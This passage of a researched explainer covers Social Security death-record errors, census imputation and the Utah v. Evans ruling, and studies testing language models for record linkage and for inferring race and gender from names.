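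She also left open a dispute about paperwork that bears on the same weakness. A 1988 statute requires federal agencies to have a written agreement to match their records by computer, and EPIC argues that SSA has never identified one that covers the expanded SAVE. SSA and DHS did sign a letter agreement on sharing information on 15 May 2025, but it became public only months later. Lawyers who reviewed it for ProPublica found few safeguards for accuracy. The agreement also doesn't bar DHS from using the Social Security data for immigration enforcement.

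### Living people in the death records

An outdated citizenship code was once correct, but SSA also made false entries in 2025 when it marked living immigrants as dead. Newspapers reported thousands of these entries in April 2025, and Senators Blumenthal and Warren put the number at about 6,100 in a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026). Neither a language model nor a matching error was involved.

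The letter describes memoranda in which Kristi Noem, then the head of DHS, asked SSA to help stop "suspected terrorists" and "convicted criminals" without lawful status from using Social Security numbers. A death entry does this by freezing the person's bank account and credit cards, stopping their benefits, and making legal work impossible. By the letter's account, officials chose the entry for these effects, regardless of whether the person had died.

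The more serious claims come from one former official, Jeremiah Schofield, a senior SSA executive who retired in October 2025. The senators released his disclosure and sworn declaration in June 2026. Schofield says that he refused to carry out the order, which SSA's lawyers had called illegal. He also alleges that DHS sent a second list, of 2.7 million people, in April 2025, and that he heard a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, explain that the people on it would either find their lives ruined and leave the country, or go to a Social Security office for help and end up in detention. His account of the motive is an allegation. The senators ask in their letter how far the plan had gone, but the letter does not establish that SSA marked anyone on the second list as dead.

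SAVE gets its death information from the same Social Security files. If a state looked up one of the 6,100 people while the false entry was still there, the search would end with the message "Deceased (per SSA record)" without checking the immigration files.

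## The US census and people who did not answer

When nobody at an address answers the census, the US Census Bureau sometimes has to decide how many people live there with only the address to go on. Its state totals determine how the 435 seats in the House of Representatives are divided among the states (apportionment), and leaving an address blank would affect a total in the same way as recording that nobody lives there. For a small share of addresses, the Bureau therefore copies the number from a similar address nearby. In 2000 and 2020 it did this with written statistical procedures, not a language model, although researchers have tested language models for linking census records.

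### Copying a neighbour

Statisticians call the method hot-deck imputation. "Hot" means that the copied value comes from the current census, whereas a "cold" deck would use an earlier one. The Supreme Court explained how the method worked in the 2000 census in *Utah v. Evans* (2002), reproduced on FindLaw. The Bureau posted a form to every address on a national list. If no form came back, staff tried up to six times to reach the household by phone or in person. Even then, the Bureau didn't know whether about 0.4% of the addresses were occupied, vacant or nonexistent. It knew that about another 0.2% were occupied, but not how many people lived there.

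The Bureau filled each gap using a "donor", the closest address of the same type (house or apartment) where nobody had mailed back the form either, but a census worker had later got an answer. The Bureau presumably expected people who don't return the form to resemble one another more than they resemble people who do.

Suppose three houses stand on the same street.

| Address | What happened | Residents reported | Residents entered |
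|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Elm Street | Posted the form | 2 | 2 |
| 10 Elm Street | Never answered | Unknown | 4 (copied from number 14) |
| 14 Elm Street | Answered a census worker at the door | 4 | 4 |

Number 8 is closer to number 10, but its household posted the form, so it cannot be the donor. The street's total is 10 people. It would be eight if the Bureau accepted any neighbour as a donor, and six if it treated the house that did not answer as empty.

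The Bureau copied more when it knew less about an address. If a census worker had established that number 10 was occupied, only the household size was missing. If the Bureau knew only that the house existed, it also had to infer whether anyone lived there, and it would have counted number 10 as vacant if the donor was vacant. For some addresses, it did not know whether there was a home.

### How a seat moved from Utah to North Carolina

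Imputation added 1,172,144 people to the 2000 census, or 0.42% of the population. It raised North Carolina's total by 0.4% and Utah's by 0.2%, and the two states were competing for the last seat in the House.

The apportionment formula divides a state's population by √(n × (n − 1)) to get its priority value for an nth seat, and the seat goes to the state with the highest value. North Carolina was competing for its 13th seat and Utah for its fourth.

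| | North Carolina | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Official population | 8,067,673 | 2,236,714 |
| Divisor | √(13 × 12) = 12.49 | √(4 × 3) = 3.46 |
| Claim with imputation | 645,931 | 645,684 |
| Claim without imputation | about 643,400 | about 644,400 |

North Carolina won the seat only because of imputation. About 860 more residents would have given Utah the seat. Imputation had also moved a seat from Indiana to Florida in 1980.

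### Is a copied household part of an "actual Enumeration"?

Utah sued, arguing that imputation violated a federal law against using "sampling" for apportionment and the Constitution's requirement of an "actual Enumeration", but it lost on both points.

Seven justices agreed that the Bureau's method was not sampling. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion borrowed the government's comparison with a librarian. A librarian who counts the books on every tenth shelf and multiplies by ten is sampling. One who tries to count every book, then estimates how many belong in an empty space from the width of the books beside it, is filling in missing data. The Bureau had also set out to count everyone, and it had not picked its donors at random to represent the country.

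Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought imputation was a form of sampling, since the Census Bureau had used one selected group of households to estimate the size of others. She also doubted that it made the apportionment fairer. Seats depend on each state's share of the population, and the Bureau admitted that it had mainly pursued an accurate total. Improving the total can make the shares less accurate. If the census misses 100 people in each of two states of equal size, and imputation adds 100 to one state and 50 to the other, the national total improves but the states' shares, which were correct before, become wrong.

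Five justices held that imputation also satisfied the Constitution. Breyer read "actual" as distinguishing the census from the guesswork used to allocate seats in the first Congress, and the same sentence lets Congress decide how to count. Census workers had long asked neighbours and landlords about absent households, which is also a kind of inference. But Breyer limited the ruling to a method that the Bureau uses only after trying to reach every household, that affects a tiny share of the population, and that is much more accurate than recording zero residents.

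Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, replied that the founders knew how to estimate a population and had chosen not to. In 1782 Thomas Jefferson estimated Virginia's population from tax and militia lists because eight counties had sent no census data. When Jefferson sent the first national census results abroad in 1791, the actual returns were in black ink and the conjectures in red. Thomas argued that "a zero must remain a zero" because the founders worried more about politicians manipulating the numbers than about missing some people.

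The majority has the better argument when a census worker knows that somebody lives at number 10, because zero is the only count that must be wrong. Its argument is weaker for addresses "for which we know nothing", in the words of the Bureau's own memorandum, because there may be no home there. But entering zero everywhere also favors some states over others, because it removes the most people from the counts of states where the most households did not answer.

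Justice Antonin Scalia would have dismissed the case without deciding any of this, because a court cannot order the President or Congress to reassign a seat.

### Tax records and duplicates in 2020

By 2020 the Bureau often had another source of information about an address that had not responded. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Census Imputation Factsheet* (2021) explains that the Bureau could use tax returns, Social Security files and answers to earlier surveys, or ask a neighbour or landlord, and that it imputed answers only when these failed. *Usage of Administrative Record Modeling in the United States 2020 U.S. Census* (Mulry, Mule and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Bureau used such records to classify some addresses as occupied, vacant or nonresidential, and to list the residents of some occupied ones.

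This has an advantage over copying number 14 because the records concern people linked to number 10 itself. But a tax return may give last year's address or leave out a lodger or a grandparent. The Bureau used administrative records for about 8.4 million households, or 14% of those it had to follow up, according to *2020 Census*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. That was fewer than planned, but after the follow-up had started, the Bureau decided to accept records that no second source confirmed. The auditors considered this a risk to data quality.

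The Census Bureau still had to impute a count for 0.93% of addresses, according to its *Examining Operational Quality Metrics* (2021). The figures in O'Connor's opinion imply a rate of roughly 0.6% for 2000.

Some of the gaps in the 2020 census appeared only when the Bureau removed duplicates. A student might be listed on both a parent's form and the form for a shared flat. But if the Bureau wrongly matched two different students, it would delete one student's record. According to the National Academies, the Bureau removed duplicates before it imputed. If the deleted record was the only usable one for the flat, the Bureau then had to decide whether anyone else lived there, and might copy the answer from next door. A false match could therefore remove a real person and add an imputed one at the same address.

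JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, asked the Bureau to be clearer about its quality controls on administrative records.

### Whom the 2020 census missed

The Bureau tests its count with the Post-Enumeration Survey, which the Congressional Research Service's *The 2020 Decennial Census* calls the Bureau's principal means of assessing census quality. Interviewers list the residents of a sample of areas independently of the census, and the Bureau matches those people to their census records.

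From this survey the Bureau estimated that the 2020 total was 0.24% too low, a difference that could be due to chance. The total was this close because large errors nearly cancelled out across the whole population, though not within each group. The census failed to record 18.8 million people correctly, included 7.2 million entries that should not have been there, and contained 10.9 million wholly imputed people. For most of the imputed people, the Bureau knew the size of the household but nothing about its members.

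| Group | Estimated net error in 2020 |
|---|---|
| American Indians on reservations | 5.64% too low |
| Hispanic people | 4.99% too low |
| Black people | 3.30% too low |
| Non-Hispanic white people | 1.64% too high |
| Asian people | 2.62% too high |

In 2010 the Hispanic undercount was 1.54%. The pandemic disrupted the 2020 count, and these figures don't show how much of the change came from records or imputation. Copying answers from one household to another can spread errors, though. If the parents at number 14 forget to list their baby and their answers are copied to number 10, the census may miss a baby there as well.

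States' totals were also wrong by different amounts. Florida's was about 3.5% too low and Utah's about 2.6% too high. These estimates are the Bureau's best measure of the error, but federal law doesn't let it use them to correct the apportionment, because they come from a sample. The law does let the Bureau fill in a household that didn't answer by copying a neighboring household's data.

Three years after those estimates came out, a group of Florida Republicans sued over the 2020 census, challenging the Bureau's statistical methods, including imputation. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* lists the plaintiffs as Representative Byron Donalds, two political groups and some of the groups' officers. A federal court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the four-year deadline had passed, and dismissed an amended version in July. *ICYMI* (Pedroso, 2026),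 a press release from the National Redistricting Foundation, reports both rulings. The foundation backs the opponents of the suit and calls the suit a "backdoor attempt" to force a new census and new voting maps.

The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In October the Trump administration asked the justices to uphold the dismissal, arguing that the plaintiffs had sued too late and lacked standing, which requires an injury of their own that a court could remedy. Removing imputed people would lower Florida's total, so the state could gain a seat only if the states competing for it lost a larger share of their totals.

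### Plans for 2030

The next dispute is about whom the Bureau should count and what evidence shows where they live. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September, argues that "usual residence" involves an element of allegiance. Under it, non-citizens without a green card would no longer count towards apportionment. Opponents answer that the Fourteenth Amendment requires counting the "whole number of persons" in each state. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes that no census has ever left out residents because of their immigration status.

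The proposal would also treat tax returns and W-2 forms, on which employers report wages, as evidence of a person's usual residence, according to Common Dreams' *Following Project 2025 Playbook, Trump Officials Unveil Plan to Rig 2030 Census* (2026). The ACLU (2026) objects that the new rules would change where citizens are counted too. For example, if someone lives in Arizona for most of the year but files taxes from Minnesota, which state counts them would depend on whether the Bureau relies on the tax return or the census form.

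Excluding some residents would also complicate imputation. Suppose that two of the four people at 14 Elm Street are citizens and two are foreign students. Only the citizens would count towards apportionment, so copying this household to number 10 would mean guessing the legal status of the people there as well as their number. The Bureau could look up people whose names it knows in other agencies' records, which may be as out of date as those that SAVE uses, but it has no names for imputed people.

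The Bureau may also have more gaps to fill. Roll Call (2026) reports that the proposal includes a possible citizenship question. According to NPR (2026), the Bureau's research has found that such a question would probably lower response rates among many of the people already least likely to answer.

Hands Off Our Census, a campaign against the proposal, reports in *The proposal* (2026) that the Bureau took comments on it until 2 November. A president who takes office in 2029 could still reverse the changes.

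### Who can challenge an imputed number

Utah could attack imputation in detail because the Bureau had written the method down. Its memoranda defined six categories of unresolved address and the donors allowed for each, and Thomas quoted them against the Bureau. The Bureau also kept imputed entries distinct from counted ones, so both sides could agree that imputation had decided the last seat. It no longer has the data to tell whether imputation affected the 1960 or 1970 apportionment. For 2020, it published rates showing how it had resolved addresses, including through interviews, neighbours, administrative records and imputation (Census Bureau, 2021).

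O'Connor pointed out that officials who may choose whether to impute could wait to see which states would gain, and documentation alone does not prevent this. Breyer thought manipulation unlikely because nobody could predict which states would gain, but his argument holds only if the Bureau commits to its method before it has the results.

A challenger also needs standing. Every justice except Scalia accepted that Utah had it because the state had lost a seat. Others have had more trouble being heard in court. When Missouri sued to exclude unauthorized immigrants from the census, several civil rights groups asked to join the case as defendants. The judge had not ruled on their request when Missouri dropped the suit in September 2026, according to *Missouri drops lawsuit after Trump administration unveils proposal to cut unauthorized immigrants* (Schneider, 2026).

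The people at 10 Elm Street have even less chance of correcting their entry. The Bureau doesn't tell a household that it has copied a neighbour's number. Its correction programme after the 2020 census, Count Question Resolution, took requests only from tribal, state and local governments, and only for limited types of error, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty & Inequality (2022). But the residents have less at stake than the people Centrelink pursued, because they won't be billed over a wrong household size.

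## Language models deciding whether two records match

Researchers are now testing whether language models can decide if two records describe the same person, which was done with written rules, statistical software and staff in the earlier cases. A language model could help with records like the Joneses', where Splink counts Betty and Elizabeth as a disagreement unless someone supplies a table of nicknames. Both forms of the name probably appear in the model's training text.

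Language models are too slow to compare every pair. In a test at Statistics Canada, a small model took about 180 minutes to compare 1,000 pairs on an ordinary processor, and a graphics processor cut that by about 70%. At the faster speed, comparing every pair in two files of 10,000 people would still take about ten years. So a fast filter, usually blocking, first picks out the plausible pairs. A program then puts each pair into a prompt that instructs the model to answer yes or no to whether the two records refer to the same person, and sometimes to give a reason. With some models, the program can also read the probability of a "yes" and use it as a score.

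After a language model has compared pairs of records, its answers still have to be combined. *Efficient Record Linkage in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), by researchers at three universities and the US Census Bureau, treats records A, B and C as one person if A matches B and B matches C, even if A and C look quite different. One incorrect match can therefore merge all the records of two different people.

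### Statistics Canada's test on uncertain pairs

In *LLM-Assisted Record Linkage*, Ather (2025) proposes using a language model only when the usual method leaves it unclear whether two records match. The paper won first prize in a competition for young statisticians (International Statistical Institute, *Announcement of Results of 2025 Young Statisticians Prize*, 2025) and later appeared in the *Statistical Journal of the IAOS*.

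The Fellegi-Sunter model first gives each pair of records a probability of being a match. In the test, only pairs between 35% and 85% counted as uncertain and went to the language model. This range reflects a value judgment that a false match is worse than a missed one. A pair that the software links automatically has at most a 15% chance of being a false match, but a pair that it rejects automatically can have up to a 35% chance of being a missed match.

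Ather used Llama 3, which anyone can download, so the records never left the agency's network. The prompt was "Do these two records refer to the same entity? Answer YES or NO". The framework treats the answer as one more piece of evidence and gives it a weight that depends on how often the model is wrong.

The test set contained 1,000 pairs of real Canadian business records, half of them confirmed matches. To make the other half difficult, Ather paired each business with the most similar record belonging to a different business. The largest of three Llama models achieved an F1 score of 0.87 out of 1, higher than the scores of two standard measures of spelling similarity. F1 combines the share of a method's links that are correct with the share of true matches it finds. The model did better partly because it could connect acronyms with full names, which may share few letters.

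The model's answers reduced the share of uncertain pairs from 44.8% to 21.5%, so about 230 fewer pairs in 1,000 would need clerical review. The size of this reduction does not show whether the model's decisions were right, and the saving is real only if they were. An agency that overestimated the model's reliability would give its answers more weight and send even fewer pairs to reviewers. The model also made more mistakes on pairs that started with a match probability near 50%, where an agency most needs help. The test used businesses, so it does not show how well the model would match personal names such as Betty and Elizabeth.

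### Updating the Jones probability

At 78%, the Jones pair falls in the uncertain range. Suppose that in earlier tests the model answered yes for 90% of true matches and for 10% of non-matches. A yes answer multiplies the odds of a match by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a no answer divides them by 9. The odds that the Jones records match start at 3.46 to 1. A yes raises them to about 31 to 1, or 97%, and a no lowers them to about 0.38 to 1, or 28%. Either answer takes the pair out of the uncertain range, so no reviewer would see it.

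Suppose the agency measured those error rates on one group but also applies them to another, whose names the model matches less accurately. In the second group, the model labels 80% of true matches and 40% of non-matches as matches. The table applies both sets of invented rates to the 220 pairs that look like the Joneses, of which 171 are true matches.

| | Group tested | Other group |
|---|---|---|
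| Matches that get a yes | 154 | 137 |
| Non-matches that get a yes | 5 | 20 |
| Matches that get a no | 17 | 34 |
| Non-matches that get a no | 44 | 29 |
| Agency's probability after a yes | 97% | 97% |
| True probability after a yes | 97% | 87% |
| Agency's probability after a no | 28% | 28% |
| True probability after a no | 28% | 54% |

The agency calculates the same probabilities for both groups, but the model makes four times as many false matches and misses twice as many true ones in the second. With a 90% threshold, the agency would link the second group's pairs that got a yes, although their true probability of being matches is only 87%. That group's pairs that got a no have close to a 50% chance of being matches and should go to clerical review, but the calculation excludes them. The agency could measure the error rates separately for each group if it has enough labelled pairs from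 each.

The update also treats the model's answer as independent evidence, even though the model reads the same surname and birth date that produced the 78%. Twins who share both could mislead the statistical method and the language model, and the update would count the coincidence twice. An agency can reduce this problem by measuring the model's error rates only on pairs that start with similar probabilities.

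### Agreement with sanctions analysts

Banks must check their customers against lists of people and companies under sanctions. OpenSanctions combines 293 sources for this purpose, including sanctions lists, company registers and records of politicians. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released 755,540 labelled pairs of these records and used samples of them to compare language models with the rule-based matcher OpenSanctions had used in production.

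The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 98.95%, against 91.33% for the older rules. The rules linked about 60% of the pairs labeled as different, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o. In one case, the rules gave a score of 0.98 to two men named Khalid Mehmood on a Pakistani list, although their identity numbers and fathers' names differed.

These scores are somewhat inflated. A third of the pairs were not judged individually. When an analyst merges two records of a politician, the system also merges the attached records of the offices that person held, and the test counts each of these as a match. A program that always answered "match" would score an F1 of 87%. GPT-4o disagreed with 1.6% of all labels. Even if all those disagreements were on pairs that an analyst had judged, the rate among those pairs would still be low, at about 2.4%.

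The remaining labels are decisions that full-time analysts made with incomplete evidence. High agreement with them shows that GPT-4o can reproduce most of these decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the model identifies people correctly. Fingerprints in Texas showed that human reviewers were too reluctant to declare a match, especially for Hispanic people and women. If the sanctions analysts had a similar tendency, a model that shared it would score higher than one that did not. It would also help to know how often two analysts agree, because if they differ on 2% of pairs, the difference between scores of 98% and 99% means little. Most of the sources are also public, so some models may have been trained on them.

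F1 also gives a false match and a missed match the same weight. The table shows how differently the matchers erred, per 10,000 pairs.

| Matcher | False matches | Missed matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older rules | 1,410 | 40 | 91.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,160 | 40 | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 70 | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 130 | 100 | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 610 | 95.5% |

All four language models had the same instructions, but Claude 3 Haiku made 29 false matches for every match it missed, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 missed ten matches for every false one it made. The older rules had a lower F1 than Opus 4.5, but they did less harm if overlooking a sanctioned person is more than about 2.4 times as bad as flagging the wrong person. GPT-4o would still be preferable to the rules unless a missed match were dozens of times as bad as a false one.

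The instructions themselves contained a value judgment. The model was to look for contradictions, disregard missing fields, and answer that the records belong together unless it found an explicit conflict. These instructions may suit a bank whose staff check each alert before acting on it, but they would be dangerous in a welfare office, because a record with few details offers little to contradict. Telangana's databases often lack birth dates and fathers' names, so a model following them could treat two men called Syed Ali as one person because the state had recorded so little about either.

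The prompt also asked for a brief explanation after the answer. Unless the model reasons before it replies, this explanation cannot have influenced the decision.

### Cancer patients in Missouri

Tests on real people's administrative records are rarer, partly because of privacy rules. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Automated Patient Record Linkage* (Beheshti, Gondara and colleagues) used data from the Missouri Cancer Registry, which links pathology reports to patients already on file. Conventional linkage software proposed the pairs, and experienced reviewers labelled each one. The researchers trained several models on 58,383 pairs from 2022 and tested them on 52,917 pairs from 2021, of which 2,356 were matches. They also tested some models without this extra training.

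| Model | Trained on registry pairs? | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | No | 0 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0 | 839 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 2,450 | 4 |

On nearly 53,000 pairs, the conventional probabilistic method made 17 errors and the best model made 6. A few wrong labels could account for much of this improvement. The test also leaves out any true match that the linkage software never proposed.

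Without training on the registry's labels, Mistral-7B made more false matches than there were true matches in the file, while Llama-3.1-8B made no false matches but missed over a third of the true ones. The two models are similar in size, and an agency choosing between them might not realize that it was also choosing between many false matches and many missed ones. Training on the labels brought both models close to the reviewers' decisions, so the reviewers' judgment of how much evidence is enough became the models' threshold.

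Beheshti and colleagues decided against using examples in the prompt as a substitute for training because a few examples strongly influenced the model's decisions. A version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, took about 26 hours on 2,736 of the harder pairs and made 98 errors, while a Llama model of the same size took 30 minutes and made 50. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

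*Leveraging Language Models for Automated Patient Record Linkage* (2025) also tested a language model as the initial filter. The model cut the 52,917 candidate pairs to 4,250 and lost three true matches. But the paper's abstract concludes that combining rules with conventional scores was more accurate and efficient for this step.

### Matching without training examples

Most agencies do not have tens of thousands of labelled pairs. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) presents EnsembleLink, a matching method that needs none. One model turns each record into a list of numbers, so that records with similar meanings have similar numbers. EnsembleLink uses these numbers and shared sequences of letters to find up to 60 candidate matches for each person. Further models and spelling comparisons then score the candidates, and the method selects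 the one with the highest combined score rather than asking a model a yes-or-no question.

In the main test on people, Dasanaike linked 2,000 North Carolina voters who had moved to a file of one million voters, using only names and birth years, and checked the links against the voters' registration numbers. EnsembleLink had an F1 of 97.5%, compared with 97.4% for Splink, so the language models added almost nothing on clean records of people.

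A harder version removed the correct record for one voter in five, so any link for those voters would be false. Bismillah Bee's husband was in a similar position, because he had no car for the state to find. EnsembleLink linked 6.5% of these voters to somebody else, Splink 8.8%, and fastLink, another program based on the Fellegi-Sunter model, 1.8%. The lowest rate was 1.0%, from fuzzylink, which has GPT-5.2 label some of the pairs and learns from those labels.

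The results also depend on the cutoff. Dasanaike chose the cutoff for EnsembleLink that maximized F1 on a labelled sample. With a fixed cutoff of 50%, which needs no labels, its F1 in the harder test fell from 96.1% to 89.2%, because it linked too many people who had no match. An agency therefore probably needs labelled pairs to choose a cutoff, even though it doesn't need them for training.

When Dasanaike replaced names such as Robert with Bob in voter records, Splink and fastLink did better than EnsembleLink by about four to six points. This does not show how well a chat model would do if asked directly whether Betty is Elizabeth, but it is a reason to test whether language models can match nicknames before relying on them to do so.

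EnsembleLink was much better when someone had swapped the first and last names or written the names in another script. On a task that linked names of people, organizations and places in six languages to their English forms, its F1 was 76%, against 4% for Splink. This gap overstates the language models' advantage, because Splink was comparing letters from different alphabets. Converting the names to Latin letters before comparing their spelling gave 35%. Smith and colleagues had found that names in different scripts were a main source of the language models' errors, which is consistent with this result because an F1 of 76% still leaves many mistakes.

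Indian records combine several of these difficulties. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) trained a model first to recognize the parts of an Indian name and then to match names for companies' identity checks. A model that can identify the family name might detect more than an extra word when comparing "Syed Hyder Ali" with a shorter version of the name.

### Chinese names and missed matches

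The main comparison of errors between ethnic groups is already old. In *Through the Fairness Lens*, Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023) tested 13 matching programs, including five based on neural networks, one of which, Ditto, uses a small pre-trained language model. For one test, the team introduced random spelling errors into the names of computer science professors in China and Germany, then had the programs match the misspelled names to the originals using only the name and country.

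| Program | Chinese matches missed | German matches missed | Chinese links that were false | German links that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto | 41% | 15% | 23% | 6% |
| DeepMatcher (neural) | 52% | 28% | 21% | 13% |
| MCAN (neural) | 60% | 30% | 14% | 6% |
| Random forest | 4% | 11% | 2% | 1% |

Shahbazi and colleagues write that the neural programs missed 44% to 75% more matches for the Chinese group, but their own results show a wider gap. The five programs missed between 1.9 and 2.7 times as many matches for Chinese names as for German ones. The 44% comes from comparing the matches that Ditto found, which were 85% of the German matches and 59% of the Chinese ones. The first figure is 44% higher than the second.

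Ditto also made more false matches among its Chinese links, so changing the threshold would not have fixed both kinds of error, as with the English intensive care records. It wrongly matched Qingming Huang with Qing-Hu Huang. The neural programs also tended to miss true matches such as "LinLin Shen" and "Linlin phen". The random forest was more accurate for both groups and missed fewer Chinese matches than German ones, so Chinese names can be matched even with so little information. But the percentages do not apply to a benefits office, because real agencies usually have a birth date as well and their clerks' errors are not random.

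In a second test, the researchers matched invented passenger lists to a no-fly list. Both were built from American criminal records, and Black people were over-represented on the no-fly list. Ditto missed 24% of the matches for Black people and 18% for white people. It also made false links: 31% of the links it made for Black people were false, compared with 22% for white people. For example, it linked a James Brown to a "Samanthai Browne". The older machine-learning programs that could handle the file made no errors.

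No published test seems to compare the matching errors of today's language models between ethnic groups on real administrative records. Smith and colleagues and Beheshti and colleagues report errors only for their files as a whole. Dasanaike does the same for record linkage, although North Carolina's voter file records race. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) identifies one possible source of unequal errors. Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and they represent some first names better than others, even when the names are socially similar. But the paper does not test matching, so it does not show whether this leads to more false or missed matches.

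The absence of evidence should worry an agency more than it would with Splink, whose weights its designers can inspect.

### Getting a threshold back

*Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), a guide for practitioners, criticizes language models for hiding the logic of matching in "opaque weights" and puts their cost at hundreds of dollars per million pairs. Clerical review of a million pairs would cost far more, so the price is a good objection to replacing the matching software Splink with a model, but a poor one to replacing staff.

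The loss of a stated threshold is the more serious problem, but an agency can partly undo it. Ather's framework keeps a probability for every pair and sets explicit limits for the uncertain range. An agency can also turn the model's own score into a probability by checking it against labelled pairs. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, found that a small language model's scores were slightly too high on records of products, research papers, songs and companies, and that a simple correction reduced the error by up to 24%. In Dasanaike's test on names in other scripts, a similar correction reduced the average error in fuzzylink's probabilities from 25 percentage points to about one.

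A corrected score can still treat groups differently. *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration* (2024) shows that a matcher can look fair at one threshold while its scores are biased overall. In one test by Shahbazi and colleagues, Ditto matched songs fairly for every genre at a threshold of 0.60 but unfairly for seven genres at 0.65. An agency that tests for fairness and later raises its threshold would have to test again.

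The same applies when it rewrites the prompt. In an experiment cited in *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), asking a model to compare candidates with one another raised F1 by 10.7 points over judging each pair separately, and letting it select from a list added another 5.3. Replacing the model can matter even more, as it did with the two Claude models on the sanctions data. A routine software update to a language model could unintentionally change the balance between false and missed matches, whereas in Splink someone has to edit a number to change it.

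### Experiments and working systems

None of these studies describes an agency that routinely links people's records based on a language model's answer. Statistics Canada's IT security team has assessed the Llama models, but Ather's next step is a larger trial and a prototype. In Missouri, running the models in the registry's full process is still future work. Smith and colleagues tested pairs that analysts had already judged and did not attempt live screening. Researchers can already download and use EnsembleLink and fuzzylink, but linking the wrong voter in a political science study affects the research data, not anyone's benefits.

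Routine use also raises a question of confidentiality. EnsembleLink, Splink and Ather's Llama models run on an agency's own computers. Fuzzylink sends the text of candidate pairs to a commercial provider, so an agency using it would disclose names and birth dates, including those of people whose records turn out not to match.

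## Language models assigning race and gender from names

To check whether its matching software misses more Black claimants than white ones, an agency has to know which claimants are Black, and often it doesn't. The application for American government-run insurance marketplaces makes its questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity optional. Sorbero, Euller and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation of Race and Ethnicity in Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment Data*, found no answer in 32.5% of 71.6 million enrolment records. The law requires some American lenders to treat applicants fairly without collecting their race, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*.

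Dropping records that lack race or ethnicity would underrepresent Black and Hispanic people. Sorbero and colleagues estimated that 15.7% of the people who had not reported this information were Black, compared with 10.9% of those who had. For Hispanic people, the figures were 26.1% and 17.9%. Agencies and researchers therefore often impute race from names and addresses, and researchers impute gender from first names. The established tools are statistical, but a language model can attempt the same task from a short instruction.

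### From a surname to a probability

The usual American method for inferring race from names is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which does not use a language model. It starts with a census table of the racial make-up of each common surname. About 94% of people with the surname Rodriguez are Hispanic, so the surname is almost enough by itself to classify someone as Hispanic. Of people with the surname Williams, 47.7% are Black and 45.8% are white, so the method needs the address as well.

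Suppose that four in every million Black Americans live in a certain neighbourhood, but only one in every million white Americans. The odds that a Williams who lives there is Black rather than white are 47.7/45.8 × 4, or about 4.2 to 1, which is a probability of 81% if other groups are ignored. In a neighbourhood with the opposite pattern, the probability would be 21%. The multiplication resembles the one in record linkage and depends on a similar assumption, that Black people called Williams are spread across neighbourhoods in the same way as other Black people.

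Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding uses surnames and addresses to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has a version that adds first names and the race codes already in its files. The Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG) File User Guide* (2026) recommends these probabilities for comparing groups and calls them unsuitable for statements about any individual.

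### The voters Haiku left blank

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compared three language models with seven conventional tools. Their main test used 19,998 voters from North Carolina, where people report their own race when they register. The sample had 5,000 white, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters, and 2,000 who had given another answer. The language models saw a name and a country code, and had to reply with one category or "Unknown". (The instruction described everyone as an academic author, including the voters.)

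The table leaves out the 2,000 voters with other answers. Pyethnicity is a small neural network trained on voter files.

| Tool | Coverage | Correct among those labelled | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| BISG | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

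Haiku has the best score in the middle column because it skipped the difficult names. On the voters Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time. When the researchers let pyethnicity skip half the voters, as Haiku had, and keep those it was most confident about, it was right 94.1% of the time.

Haiku labelled 82% of Hispanic voters and 71% of Asian voters, but only 33% of white voters and 25% of Black voters. It correctly labelled 16.8% of all Black voters. Counting its labels would put the sample at 9.7% Black, when the true share was 25%.

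The blanks included refusals to classify a person by race (21% of voters) and answers of "Unknown" (29%). The wording of the request had a large effect on both. Adding the voter's county, which should help, cut Haiku's coverage from 54% to 31%, perhaps because the request then looked more like a question about an identifiable person. In a trial on 200 names, telling the model that the results would be aggregated for research raised coverage from 50% to 82% but lowered accuracy from 80% to 61%. Asking for "ethnic or cultural background" produced usable answers for 1% of the names.

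Gender showed the same pattern. Pipal and colleagues used 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet, deliberately including many that both men and women have. A label counted as correct if it matched the name's more common gender. Haiku labelled 8.2% of the names and was correct on 85.1% of those. Genderize.io, a service that looks up name frequencies, labelled 79.3% and was correct on 70.4% of those. On the 735 names that both labelled, they were equally accurate, at 85.4%. Gemini was more accurate than Genderize.io on the names they both labelled, at 87.7% against 80.9%.

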